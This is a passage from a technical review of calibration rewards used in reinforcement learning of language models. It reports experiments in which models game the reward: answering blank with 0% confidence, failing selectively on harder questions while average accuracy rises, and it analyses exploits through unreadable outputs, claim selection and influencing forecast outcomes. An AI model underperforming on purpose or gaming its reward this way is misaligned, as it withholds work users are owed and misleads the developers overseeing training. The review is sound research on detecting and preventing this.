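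The theorem shows that boundedness is neither necessary nor sufficient for a scoring rule to be safe. Boundedness guarantees only that some finite bonus will be enough. The double-weight Brier score is bounded but still hackable because its bonus is too small, and the hybrid is safe even though it is unbounded. This corrects the common explanation, given in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), that the Brier score is safe because it is bounded. Damani and colleagues also state their general result for bounded rules.

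An unlimited penalty can give the policy an incentive to answer wrongly, depending on where it applies. The log score has an unlimited penalty for a wrong answer at 100% confidence and for a right answer at 0%. Only the second creates this incentive, because a policy that is probably wrong has to report low confidence to avoid a large penalty, and an occasional right answer then incurs a very large one.

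*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) shows that the Brier reward with a bonus of 1 also measures how well someone would do by using the reported confidence to decide whether to act on an answer. Suppose this person acts only if the confidence is at least t. They score 1 − t if they act and the answer is right, −t if they act and it is wrong, and 0 if they ignore it. The reward equals twice their score, averaged over all thresholds t from 0 to 1.

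Nobody acts on a blank answer given with 0% confidence, so it scores 0 at every threshold. An honest attempt with probability p of being correct gains p − t on average at each threshold t below p and scores 0 at the rest, so it never does worse than the blank. Tan and colleagues prove that every non-hackable reward is a weighted combination of these threshold scores, possibly with fixed amounts added that don't favor wrong answers.

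### Failing only some of the time

A policy can exploit a hackable reward by failing in only some of its responses. Tan and colleagues consider a question that the policy would get right with probability c, where V, the expected reward for honest reporting, is higher at some lower probability p. The policy can make a real attempt in a fraction p/c of its responses, write gibberish in the rest, and report p in all of them. Its chance of being right is then p, so its reports are honest and it earns V(p) instead of V(c).

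For example, on the 40% question under the log score with a bonus of 1, the policy could attempt only one response in four and report 10% every time. It would earn −0.23 on average, compared with −0.27 for honest effort. Cutting accuracy only to 30% would lower the reward to −0.31. Partial failure earns more than honest effort only when accuracy drops below about 15%, and failing every time still earns the most.

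The same policy can also hack the reward on only some questions. Under the log score with this bonus, it maximizes its reward by making an honest attempt when its chance of being correct is above 65% and giving a blank answer when it is lower. Tan and colleagues warn that such selective hacking could be hard to debug, and that developers could miss it if overall accuracy rises during training.

### Results with the Brier score and a bonus of 1

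Damani and colleagues call training with this reward Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR). They trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, sampling 32 responses to each. One third of the questions kept both paragraphs needed to answer them, one third kept only one, and one third kept neither. They also trained a version on mathematics problems and repeated the HotpotQA experiment with two other models.

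| Model and training data | Test | Correctness reward: accuracy, ECE | RLCR: accuracy, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 63.0%, 0.37 | 62.1%, 0.03 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | Six other datasets | 53.9%, 0.46 | 56.2%, 0.21 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | Three mathematics sets | 72.9%, 0.26 | 72.7%, 0.10 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | Five other datasets | 52.5%, 0.49 | 50.9%, 0.25 |
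| OLMo-2-7B, HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 61.7%, 0.38 | 61.3%, 0.09 |
| Qwen3-8B, HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 62.7%, 0.36 | 61.8%, 0.23 |

RLCR is better calibrated in every row, but its accuracy is 0.2 to 1.6 points lower in five of the six. The HotpotQA test has 1,000 questions, so each of its accuracy figures has a standard error of about 1.5 points. None of the HotpotQA differences is large enough to suggest deliberate failure.

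Part of the calibration gain came from the analysis the model writes before it reports its confidence. When Damani and colleagues told the trained model to skip the analysis, ECE on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09, still far below 0.37, and accuracy was 61.7%.

One variant did lose accuracy, but for a different reason. Damani and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 500 examples of uncertainty analysis before training it with RLCR on mathematics. It scored only 43.8% on the five other datasets. They read its outputs and found that it often reached the right answer in its reasoning, then put a seemingly random number in the answer field. Telling it in the prompt not to do this raised accuracy to 49.8%. A fall in accuracy after calibration training can therefore come from a bad formatting habit, and reading the outputs is an easy way to distinguish this from hacking.

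### The log score with a bonus of 1

Damani and colleagues also tested the log score with the same bonus, first on an artificial task designed to keep the model uncertain. Each question has five options, or "arms", with hidden probabilities. The model sees zero to five past draws, then predicts the next one and states its confidence. The prompt allows the model to answer −1 with confidence 0 if it is really unsure.

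Qwen2.5-7B was trained on 10,000 such questions with each reward. With the log score, the model quickly learned to answer −1 with 0% confidence on nearly every question, and its accuracy was 0%. With the Brier score, it kept making real predictions and was right 34.4% of the time, with an expected calibration error of 0.02.

The break-even probability explains this result well. If all sets of hidden probabilities are equally likely beforehand, even five identical draws give the best guess only a 60% chance of being right. That is below the log score's break-even point of 65%, so −1 is the best response to every question in the task. On the same assumption, the highest possible expected accuracy is about 33%, so the model trained with the Brier score was predicting about as well as possible.

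The second test used HotpotQA and the same training set-up as RLCR. The model trained with the log score was right 59.5% of the time, compared with 62.1% for the model trained with the Brier score, and its ECE was 0.07 instead of 0.03. Its average accuracy on the six other datasets was 53.6%, compared with 56.2%. Damani and colleagues saw no sign of reward hacking and concluded that it may not occur on many datasets, depending on the data and model size.

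That conclusion is weaker than it looks. In training, a third of the questions lacked both paragraphs needed to answer them, and another third lacked one. The model had the most to gain from failing on these questions, but the HotpotQA test included none like them, so it could not show those failures. An average over six other datasets would not necessarily show them either.

### Accuracy by difficulty

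Tan and colleagues' experiment is more revealing because they reported accuracy separately for easy, medium and hard questions. They trained Qwen 2.5 (3B) Instruct for 500 steps on each of four datasets, with eight responses per question, and applied the reward to the whole response. The model reported an integer from 0 to 100, and the grader converted it to a probability between 1/202 and 201/202, which kept the log score finite.

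Two of the datasets, BigMath and DeepMath, contain mathematics problems. The other two are HotpotQA and a modified version of it. In the modified version, easy questions keep both paragraphs needed to answer them, medium questions keep one, and hard questions keep neither, so the model has to rely on what it remembers.

| Dataset and difficulty | Correctness only | Log, bonus of 1 | Double-weight Brier, bonus of 1 | Brier, bonus of 1 |
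|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigMath, easy | 95.4% | 93.9% | 95.3% | 95.3% |
| BigMath, medium | 75.5% | 69.8% | 75.2% | 74.8% |
| BigMath, hard | 32.3% | 27.5% | 31.9% | 31.2% |
| DeepMath, easy | 53.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 51.1% |
| DeepMath, medium | 39.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 38.0% |
| DeepMath, hard | 41.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 39.8% |
| Modified HotpotQA, easy | 62.7% | 20.2% | 53.0% | 63.2% |
| Modified HotpotQA, medium | 42.5% | 6.2% | 23.2% | 41.8% |
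| Modified HotpotQA, hard | 21.0% | 2.0% | 9.6% | 20.3% |
| HotpotQA | 65.7% | 64.7% | 65.1% | 65.0% |

Of the three calibration rewards, only the Brier score with a bonus of 1 is safe under the theorem. It kept accuracy within about two points of that achieved with the correctness reward on every dataset. With the other two, accuracy collapsed on DeepMath and fell less severely on modified HotpotQA. By the end of training, the model sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. Without any bonus, the Brier and log scores both reduced accuracy to nearly zero on all four datasets.

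On modified HotpotQA, both scoring rules reduced the number of right answers more on harder questions. Compared with the correctness reward, the log score led to 68% fewer right answers on easy questions, 85% fewer on medium ones and 90% fewer on hard ones. For the double-weight Brier score, the reductions were 16%, 45% and 54%. Tan and colleagues take this as evidence that the model learned to fail selectively on harder questions.

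The double-weight Brier result is the clearest evidence that boundedness is not the criterion, because the Brier penalty never exceeded 2 and the model still stopped answering on DeepMath. But when Tan and colleagues cut the log score's weight to about a fifth, the bonus became large enough for every report the grader allowed, and accuracy stayed close to that under the correctness reward.

### How much the break-even probabilities explain

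The break-even probabilities correctly rank the rewards by how much damage they do. The log score breaks even at 65% and the double-weight Brier score at 50%, and the log score does at least as much damage in every row of the table.

The break-even probabilities also match the results on the four datasets, if one compares them with average accuracy. Under the correctness reward, the model averaged 67% on BigMath and 66% on HotpotQA, just above the log score's break-even probability and well above the double-weight Brier score's. Accuracy held up on both datasets under the scoring rules. With the correctness reward, the model averaged 42% on both DeepMath and modified HotpotQA, below both break-even probabilities, and under the scoring rules its accuracy collapsed or fell sharply.

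A policy that judged each question separately would give up only on those where its probability of being right was below break-even, so it isn't obvious that average accuracy should matter. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) offers a likely explanation. It analyzes a simpler reward, which gives 1 for a right answer, a penalty for a wrong one, and 0 for abstaining. Under this reward, a policy can collapse into abstaining on everything only if answering everything would score below 0 on average. The paper also proves that tabular policies, which learn a separate decision for each kind of question, do not collapse.

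A language model uses the same parameters for every question, so when training reinforces blank answers on hard questions, it also makes them more likely on easy ones. If most attempts to answer lose points, training does little to counter this. The analysis covers an explicit option to abstain rather than a confidence report, but a blank answer with 0% confidence has the same role here.

The easy questions in modified HotpotQA fit this explanation. They keep both needed paragraphs, like the questions in ordinary HotpotQA, and models trained with the correctness reward reach similar accuracy on both, 62.7% and 65.7%. But under the log score, accuracy was 20.2% when training also included questions with missing paragraphs and 64.7% when it did not. The reward and the difficulty were almost the same, so the break-even probability alone can't explain a gap of more than 44 points.

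It also does not explain how bad the damage will be. The model had the same average accuracy on DeepMath as on modified HotpotQA, but it abandoned DeepMath completely, including the easy third, where it could get 53% right. It could get only 32% right on the hard third of BigMath, far below both break-even probabilities, but it kept most of that accuracy.

The BigMath result is plausible because an average accuracy of 32% can cover questions of very different difficulty. A model might nearly always solve a third of the problems and almost never solve the rest. Giving up on the rest would then barely reduce accuracy. The break-even probability applies to the policy's estimate of success on each attempt, and these estimates separated correct from incorrect answers much better on BigMath than on HotpotQA. The model trained with the log score had an AUROC of 0.86 on BigMath and 0.64 on HotpotQA.

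Results also depend on the model. Tan and colleagues trained a stronger one, Qwen 3 (4B), with the log score and the same bonus. On DeepMath it didn't collapse and reached 78.7% accuracy, above the break-even probability. (The run with a correctness reward isn't a useful comparison because it had trouble with the required output format and scored only 45.3%.) On modified HotpotQA, where it averaged 43.7% under the correctness reward, it failed selectively rather than on every question. Average accuracy below the break-even probability seems to make a collapse possible but not certain.

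The largest unexplained difference is between the two research groups' results. Both groups trained with the log score and a bonus of 1 on HotpotQA questions, some of which had paragraphs removed. On questions that kept both paragraphs, the seven-billion-parameter model of Damani and colleagues answered 59.5% correctly, compared with 20.2% for the three-billion-parameter model of Tan and colleagues. Model size is only one possible explanation, because the groups also used different learning rates, numbers of responses per question, and rules for marking an answer correct.

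Chance probably matters too. Between the minimum of the curve and the break-even probability, a blank answer earns more on average than an honest attempt, but the policy has to discover this by chance. The model found the blank answer quickly in the five-arm task, where the prompt described it, but HotpotQA prompts don't mention it. Models also start out overconfident, and at high reported confidence right answers earn much more than wrong ones, so early training pushes toward accuracy. The danger comes later, once the model has learned to report low confidence on hard questions, and a short training run could end before that point.

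### How average accuracy can hide selective hacking

The problem Tan and colleagues warned about occurred in practice with Qwen 3 (4B). These are its results on modified HotpotQA before training and after training with two rewards.

| Questions | Before training | Log, bonus of 1 | Correctness only |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 31.5% | 33.3% | 43.7% |
| Easy | 53.9% | 62.8% | 66.6% |
| Medium | 29.1% | 26.3% | 43.4% |
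| Hard | 11.4% | 10.5% | 21.3% |

During training with the log score, overall accuracy rose by almost two points because the gain on easy questions outweighed the losses on medium and hard ones. A developer who watched only overall accuracy would have missed those losses. Compared with a model trained with the correctness reward, the model answered only about half as many hard questions correctly. The double-weight Brier score had a similar effect on Qwen 2.5 (3B), whose overall accuracy rose from 27.9% to 28.6% while its accuracy on hard questions fell from 12.2% to 9.6%.

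Hard questions also have little influence on average accuracy. If a model can get 21% of the hardest third right but stopped attempting those questions, its overall accuracy would fall by only seven percentage points.

Calibration metrics make the problem harder to see, because a hacked model can score better on them. On modified HotpotQA, Qwen 2.5 (3B) trained with the log score had an accuracy of 9.5%, an ECE of 0.02 and an AUROC of 0.97. With the safe Brier reward, it had an accuracy of 41.7%, an ECE of 0.06 and an AUROC of 0.75. The hacked model, trained with the log score, has a high AUROC because a blank answer with 0% confidence is easy to tell apart from a real attempt.

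Accuracy minus the Brier score equals the average RLCR reward. It is 0.05 for the hacked model and 0.21 for the one trained with the safe Brier reward, so it ranks those two correctly. But the model trained only for correctness gets −0.13, despite being right 42.0% of the time, because its confidence is so inflated. The hacked model, which has stopped answering most questions, therefore scores higher than one that tries to answer them all. Comparing accuracy at each difficulty level with that of a run trained only for correctness is a more direct test for hacking.

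## Blank outputs, constant confidence and choosing what to be scored on

A large enough correctness bonus removes the reward for deliberate errors, but a policy can still find other ways to score well without informing anyone. It might report the same confidence on every question, write something the grader can't read, decline to answer, make only easy claims, or influence the event it forecasts. Researchers have observed some of these behaviors in training and derived others only from the mathematics.

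### Constant confidence

Suppose a model gets half of its questions right 90% of the time and the other half 30% of the time. Always reporting 60%, its average accuracy, gives an ECE of zero, as with the constant 40% reports described earlier. But its Brier loss (the squared error, without the minus sign) is then 0.24, while honest reports of 90% and 30% would average 0.15.

The constant report is 0.3 away from each true probability, and squaring that distance gives the difference of 0.09. Any strictly proper rule penalizes such a gap, so a model can game ECE by reporting constant confidence but can't game the reward that way.

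Training can still settle on a constant report of 60%, because most of the available reward comes from learning that single number. A model that starts by reporting 100% everywhere loses 0.40 on average. Moving to a constant 60% saves 0.16, and telling the two kinds of question apart saves only another 0.09. The signal for that second step is also noisier. On questions the model gets right 90% of the time, a report of 90% loses 0.81 when the answer is wrong, while a report of 60% loses 0.36. The policy also has to sample reports other than 60% to learn from them. If nothing inside the model distinguishes the two kinds of question, 60% is the best report it can make.

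Bani-Harouni and colleagues and Band and colleagues both warn about constant confidence, but the models they trained used a wide range of confidence levels. The closest observed case is a model whose confidence Damani and colleagues trained separately, which had an AUROC of only 0.53. A milder loss of detail is better documented. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* evaluated a model trained with RLCR and found that every confidence the model reported was a multiple of 0.1, although the prompt allowed more decimal places.

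### Unreadable responses

The scoring rule can't score a response without a readable confidence report, so the designer must choose a reward for that case. If this reward is higher than what a readable response would receive, the model benefits from giving an unreadable one.

In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on questions from Polymarket, a prediction market, with the negative Brier score as the reward. An unreadable forecast earned −1 in training, the worst possible Brier reward. In evaluation, it counted as a loss of 0.25, the same as a forecast of 50%. They also list a training reward of −0.25 for the evaluation rule, so it is unclear whether any training run used that rule.

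If an unreadable forecast earns a reward of −1, it never scores higher than a readable one. If it earns −0.25, a calibrated model still gains nothing by writing one, because its honest forecasts never average below −0.25. But an overconfident model that reports 95% for events that happen 60% of the time averages about −0.36, so it would score higher by writing something unreadable. The −0.25 penalty is therefore most dangerous early in training, when models tend to be overconfident.

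Without safeguards, one version of Turtel and colleagues' model produced gibberish, switching between English and Chinese or leaving phrases unfinished. But their examples are of garbled reasoning, not missing forecasts, so they don't show the model exploiting the penalty. The researchers added a scorer that deducts reward for gibberish, out-of-place foreign text and missing explanations. They also write that formatting errors set the reward to zero. If they mean the whole reward, that would be a serious mistake, because zero is the highest possible reward under a negative Brier score.

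Bani-Harouni and colleagues scale their clipped log score to run from −1 to 1 and give a badly formatted response −3, which is lower than any readable response can score. In experiments where each question has several answers, they multiply the reward by 5 but don't say whether the penalty grows too. If it stays at −3, a model that always reports full confidence would average below −3 when its chance of being right is under 20%. This is a realistic case, since their untrained model was right only about 25% of the time on that dataset.

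The reward function in *LoVeC* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) contains a small version of this mistake. The model is trained to rate its confidence from 0 to 10 after each sentence. The code gives −30 for a missing or invalid rating, about −31.6 for a completely false sentence rated 10, and about −30.1 for a completely true one rated 0, so the model scores slightly higher by leaving out the rating than by giving either of those two. The flaw affects only the two extreme ratings, since a false sentence rated 9 scores about +17 and a true one rated 1 about +19.

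| Reward | Readable responses | Unreadable response | When the unreadable response earns more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues, training | −1 to 0 | −1 | Never |
| Turtel and colleagues, lenient rule | −1 to 0 | −0.25 | When the forecast is more than 50 points from the outcome |
| Bani-Harouni and colleagues, single answers | −1 to 1 | −3 | Never |
| Zhang and colleagues | −31.6 to 33.1 | −30 | When a completely false sentence has a rating of 10, or a completely true one a rating of 0 |
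| Unclipped log score | −∞ to 0 | −M | When the actual outcome had a forecast probability below e^(−M) |

The last row has no safe value of M. With a penalty of −3, an unreadable response scores better than any forecast that gave less than about 5% to what happened. With −10, the limit falls to about 0.005%, but a model can always report something more extreme. If it reports 100% on an uncertain answer, its expected reward is minus infinity, so any finite penalty is better. A calibrated model that reports honestly never averages below −0.69, so if the penalty is larger than that, it has no reason to write nonsense, and the danger again comes from overconfident models.

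### Abstention as an action

Some designers let the model abstain. As described earlier, the reward is 1 for a right answer, −λ for a wrong one, and 0 for abstaining. An answer with probability p of being right earns (1 + λ)p − λ on average, so answering beats abstaining when p exceeds λ/(1 + λ). With λ = 3, this threshold is 75%.

The model with 90% and 30% questions earns an average of 0.6 when it answers a 90% question and −1.8 when it answers a 30% question. The best policy answers only the 90% questions and averages 0.3 over all questions. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* explains how training can instead make a model decline nearly every question.

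Let σ be the probability of answering, and let v be its logit, ln(σ/(1 − σ)), which training adjusts. The gradient of the expected reward with respect to v is

σ(1 − σ) · [(1 + λ)p − λ].

At first, the model answers almost everything, which in the example loses 0.6 per question on average. Because the model uses the same parameters for all questions, training it to abstain on the 30% questions also makes it less likely to answer the 90% questions.

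The factor σ(1 − σ) shrinks as σ falls. It is 0.25 when the model answers half the time, about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time, and about 0.0001 when it answers 0.01% of the time. Answering the 90% questions would still increase the expected reward, but the gradient toward answering them has almost disappeared.

The usual safeguard is a KL penalty for moving away from the starting model. If that model's logit was v₀, the gradient of the penalty with respect to v is σ(1 − σ)(v − v₀). This contains the same vanishing factor, σ(1 − σ), so the pull toward the starting model fades along with the reward signal. A KL penalty in the opposite direction would keep the model answering some of the time, because that penalty grows without limit as σ approaches zero.

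The collapse can look like improvement on a training curve. Under the "collapse law", average reward starts below zero and rises toward it, with the remaining loss shrinking roughly in proportion to 1/t after t units of training time. The proof assumes that answering every question gives a negative average reward, that questions share a bounded internal signal, that abstention is a separate action, and that the decision to answer follows a simplified model.

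The experiments trained a full language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on a mixture of questions chosen so that answering everything would lose reward. The model had to begin each response with one of two tokens, one for answering and one for refusing. On 500 questions that the model could usually answer correctly, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps in all three runs. When forced to answer, the model was still right 94–97% of the time. In a control, the researchers removed the reward signal from the low-accuracy questions, and the median stayed at 1.000. At the end of the collapsed run, the reward gradient was zero and the KL gradient was below 2 × 10⁻¹⁰.

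A seven-billion-parameter model also collapsed by step 10 and stayed near a 0.01% chance of answering for about 6,000 steps. Its median then recovered to 1.0 by the end, so the collapse isn't necessarily permanent. But a developer with an ordinary training budget might never see the recovery.

The proposed fix makes the model answer every question and report a confidence. Its reward combines the Brier score with a correctness bonus greater than 1. The system abstains only after training, by withholding answers whose confidence is below a chosen level. If the model reports confidence q and its answer is correct with probability p, the gradient of the expected Brier reward is 2(p − q), which doesn't vanish when the model rarely expresses high confidence. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the Brier reward with a bonus of exactly 1,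 which is the threshold average described earlier, because training with a randomly sampled threshold in each prompt was unstable.

The repair raised the share of questions the 1.5-billion-parameter model answered at deployment from 47% to about 80%, and its accuracy from 43% to 69%. Its Brier loss fell from 0.27 to 0.22. In these runs, a small added layer read the confidence from the model's internal state, so the results don't show whether the repair works when the model states its confidence in words.

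Models can also be trained successfully with abstention as an action. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* trained a four-billion-parameter model to answer only when its chance of being right exceeded a target in the prompt. As the target rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. The method changed how the algorithm computes advantages and limited the largest penalties as training went on. It also included low targets, which give answering a higher expected reward than abstaining on many questions, so the result doesn't contradict the collapse law. The result suggests that a varied mixture of targets and a carefully scaled reward can prevent runaway refusal without removing the option to abstain.

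### Choosing which claims to make

In a long answer, the policy also chooses how many claims the grader will score, and which ones. Suppose it writes five claims, each with an 80% chance of being true, and reports 80% for each. Under the Brier score, each claim scores −0.16 on average, for a sum of −0.80. Deleting four claims raises the sum to −0.16, and an empty answer scores 0. Since no claim can score above 0, summing the scores rewards the policy for making fewer claims.

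Averaging the scores removes the advantage of brevity but rewards padding. The five claims average −0.16, and adding five obvious truths at 100% confidence improves the average to −0.08. Adding five obvious falsehoods at 0% confidence would have the same effect.

A correctness bonus of 1 for each claim makes the false sentences unattractive, but the model can still raise its score by choosing which claims to make. An honest 80% claim earns 0.64 on average, so summing the scores rewards adding almost any claim, however trivial. Averaging them still favors the safest claims, since adding five obvious truths to five 80% claims raises the average from 0.64 to 0.82.

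*LoVeC* averages a modified log score over sentences and applies the reward to the whole response. In its published code, a true sentence rated 10 gets about 33.1, a false one rated 0 gets about 31.6, and an honestly rated sentence with a 50% chance of being true gets only about 27.7. The policy could therefore increase its reward by replacing uncertain sentences with safe truths or obvious falsehoods.

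Zhang and colleagues found little sign that it did. Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 134 words per answer before training and 131 after reinforcement learning, and its factuality score rose only from 0.72 to 0.73. The variety of its sentences and vocabulary barely changed. A large increase in either safe truths or falsehoods should have moved the factuality score, although a mixture of the two could have left it unchanged.

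Zhang and colleagues got stronger evidence by also having the trained model rate sentences that the original model had written, so it couldn't choose the claims. Its Brier loss on these sentences was 0.057, compared with 0.091 for a model with only supervised training. When each model rated its own text, the losses were 0.060 and 0.089. The improvement was about the same in both cases, so choosing easier claims can't explain most of it.

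Band and colleagues avoid much of the problem by scoring a reader's forecast on a specific question. If the model's paragraph leaves out the relevant claim, the reader has less reason to give the right answer a high probability, and the reward falls. Adding unrelated truths doesn't help.

Band and colleagues did notice vaguer claims when they tested their models on biographies, a task outside the training data, where the grader scored whatever claims it extracted from each biography. They suggest that less precise claims partly explain why their supervised model was more accurate than a model trained directly for factuality. The vagueness was already present before reinforcement learning, so the scoring rule didn't create it. The risk that models will exploit these rewards by choosing which claims to make is therefore still inferred, but the biographies show how vague claims can improve an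 accuracy score.

### Making events easier to predict

A forecast can change the event it describes. If a newspaper predicts a bank run, readers may withdraw their money and cause one. Researchers call such forecasts *performative*. The classical theory excludes them, and *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) cites a 1956 paper by McCarthy that explicitly assumes the forecaster cannot influence the event.

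The expected reward for an honest forecast is a convex function of the event's probability, so it is highest at the ends, where the outcome is certain. Under the Brier score, an honest forecast has an expected score of −0.25 for an event with a 50% chance and about −0.05 for an event with a 95% chance, so a forecaster who can choose between them does better with the second. Making an event more predictable also raises the expected score, even if every forecast is accurate. A model that deliberately answers wrong exploits the same curve, but by changing its own answer instead of an outside event.

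*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) calls a forecast a *fixed point* if it matches the probability that results from announcing it. In the paper's example of a bank run, the fixed points are 10%, 60% and 90%. Under the Brier score, the forecaster's expected score is −0.09 at 10% or 90% and −0.24 at 60%. The forecaster therefore has a reason to avoid 60%, but no reason to prefer a 10% chance of a bank run to a 90% chance.

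It can do better still by being inaccurate. In the same example, a forecast of 100% raises the actual probability of a bank run to 94.6%. The forecast still exaggerates the risk, but its expected reward of −0.054 is the highest possible.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper scoring rule has cases where the best forecast is not a fixed point, even when only one fixed point exists. Under fairly mild assumptions about how forecasts affect events, the best forecast is almost never a fixed point that gives every outcome some chance. In simulations of 948 simple random worlds with five possible outcomes, the average distance between the best forecast and the resulting probabilities was 0.10.

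For events with two outcomes, they show that a scoring rule can make this error arbitrarily small if the forecaster's influence has a known limit. The rule is impractical, however, because the stakes must vary exponentially. Accuracy on forecasts near 67% might matter vastly more than accuracy on forecasts near 50%, so a model trained with the rule could become poor at forecasting events with even odds. The rule also still favors some fixed points over others. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

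Changing the training objective is more promising. If an algorithm holds the outcome probabilities constant while it improves the forecast, then updates them and repeats, it can converge to a fixed point without favoring the most predictable one. Ordinary reinforcement learning on published forecasts wouldn't hold them constant, because the reward for each sampled forecast includes the effect of publishing it.

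Other work changes what the forecaster reports or how the user checks the report. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, had already shown that proper rules can reward manipulation and proposed a simple class of rules that discourages it in a model with audits. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* instead uses conditional forecasts and adapts classical scoring rules to grade them.

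This problem remains theoretical for language models. Turtel and colleagues, for example, trained on already resolved questions, so their model's forecasts could not affect the outcomes. The incentive to influence outcomes would appear if a developer published a model's forecasts, waited for the events and then used the results to reward the model.

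## What the log score's unlimited penalty does to training

The log score's unlimited penalty can give a policy an incentive to answer wrongly, as described earlier. It can also disrupt training without this incentive, for instance when the policy forecasts an event it can't influence. The severity depends on how the training algorithm uses the score. The log score works well as a loss in ordinary supervised training, but as a reward for sampled text it can cause updates of almost any size.

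### The log score as a loss

In supervised training, a model that predicts a yes-or-no event usually computes a number z and converts it into a probability with the logistic function, q = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). If its loss L is the log score with a minus sign, the derivative of L with respect to q is (q − y) / (q(1 − q)), where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. This derivative grows without limit as a wrong forecast approaches certainty. But training adjusts z, and the derivative of q with respect to z is q(1 − q). Multiplying the two gives

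dL/dz = q − y.

The q(1 − q) terms cancel, so the gradient never exceeds 1 in size. If the model gives 99.9% to an event that doesn't happen, its loss is 6.9 and its gradient is 0.999. At 99.9999%, the loss doubles to 13.8, but the gradient is still just under 1. Only the gradient changes the model, so the size of the loss does no harm.

The Brier score has no such cancellation. Its gradient is 2(q − y)·q(1 − q), which is only about 0.002 for the same 99.9% mistake. Training with the Brier score as a loss therefore corrects the most confident mistakes very slowly, while the log score's gradient is close to its maximum for those mistakes.

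### The log score as a reward

When a model samples its confidence as text, the training algorithm uses a different gradient, the product

advantage × ∇ ln π(report),

where π(report) is the probability that the policy samples that report. The second factor is the direction that makes the report more likely. Its size is moderate: measured at the scores that the model converts into token probabilities, no component exceeds 1 for any token. The first factor is the raw reward minus the group's mean. Nothing in the product plays the part of q(1 − q), so a penalty of 13.8 pushes about twice as hard as a penalty of 6.9.

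The Brier reward always lies between −1 and 0, so no advantage can exceed 1 in size before further scaling. This makes the Brier score steadier than the log score as a reward, even though a model trained with it as a loss learns slowly from confident mistakes. *AlphaBet* (2026), which trains forecasting agents, accordingly sets a minimum probability for its log reward but not for its Brier reward.

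The source of the noise is easier to see in a simpler case, where a model picks one option from a list and its confidence in an option is the probability p that it picks it. *Narrow Decision Models* shows that a reward of c − p, where c is 1 for the right option and 0 for a wrong one, produces on average exactly half the update of supervised training on the Brier score. This reward always lies between −1 and 1.

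To match supervised training on the log score, the reward would have to be 1/p for the right option and 0 for the others. The average push on the right option is then 1 − p, the same bounded value as before, but its mean square is (1 − p)²/p, which grows without limit as p approaches 0. If the right option has a probability of 0.1%, the model learns nothing from about 999 samples in 1,000, and the remaining one gives a push about 1,000 times larger than the average. The expected update matches supervised training, but any actual update is likely to be far from it.

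Sampling does much less damage with the bounded reward. *SanSi* (2026) trained a model of this kind three times with the sampled bounded reward and three times with a supervised loss. The sampled reward gave an average accuracy of 71.7% and an average ECE of 0.076, compared with 72.0% and 0.093 for the supervised loss. *Narrow Decision Models* still uses the supervised loss where the right option is known, because that avoids sampling noise.

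### One extreme forecast in a group of eight

Suppose the policy samples eight forecasts of an event that doesn't happen. Seven give it 70% and one gives it 99.9%. Under the log score, the 70% forecasts earn ln 0.3 = −1.20 each and the 99.9% forecast earns ln 0.001 = −6.91, so the mean is −1.92. Under the Brier score, the rewards are −0.49 and −1.00, and the mean is −0.55. The table gives the mean-centered advantages and shows how they change as the highest forecast moves toward 100%.

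| Outlier's forecast | Log: each 70% forecast | Log: outlier | Brier: each 70% forecast | Brier: outlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | +0.71 | −4.99 | +0.06 | −0.44 |
| 99.9999% | +1.58 | −11.04 | +0.06 | −0.45 |
| 10⁻¹⁵ short of 100% | +4.17 | −29.17 | +0.06 | −0.45 |
| Exactly 100% | +∞ | Undefined | +0.06 | −0.45 |

Under both rules, the outlier's advantage is seven times as large as each of the others, because advantages in a group add up to zero. Their absolute sizes also matter, because a training step adds up the updates from many questions. In a more ordinary group for the same event, with four forecasts of 60% and four of 80%, the advantages are ±0.35 under the log score and ±0.14 under the Brier score. The 99.9% outlier therefore counts about 14 times as much as an ordinary forecast under the log score, but only about three times as much under the Brier score.

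The outlier also distorts what the policy learns from the other seven forecasts. A forecast of 70% was poor because the event didn't happen, but it receives an advantage of +0.71, twice what the better forecasts in the ordinary group receive. Training then makes a forecast of 70% more likely only because another forecast was much worse. The same happens under the Brier score, but the advantage is just +0.06. These distortions average out over enough groups, but more extreme outliers require more groups.

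### Reports of exactly 100%

If the outlier reports exactly 100%, its reward is ln 0, which is minus infinity (some software stops with an error here). The group's mean is then minus infinity too. Subtracting it gives each 70% forecast an advantage of plus infinity and leaves the outlier's advantage undefined (infinity minus infinity), so no response in the group has a usable advantage.

The training step adds this group's undefined gradient to those of all the other groups, so the total is also undefined, and applying it can overwrite the model's parameters with undefined values. The common safeguard of shrinking an oversized gradient to a fixed length doesn't help, because scaling can't make an infinite or undefined number finite. A single right answer with a report of exactly 0% has the same effect.

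Language models often report 100% confidence. Damani and colleagues asked for a number between 0 and 1 inclusive, and on datasets outside its training, their model trained only for correctness came to report 100% whether or not it was right. If training with the log score started from that model, the first batch would very probably include a wrong answer at 100%, which gets an infinite penalty. Anyone who uses the log score as a reward therefore has to limit the penalty somehow.

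### Rare reports of certainty

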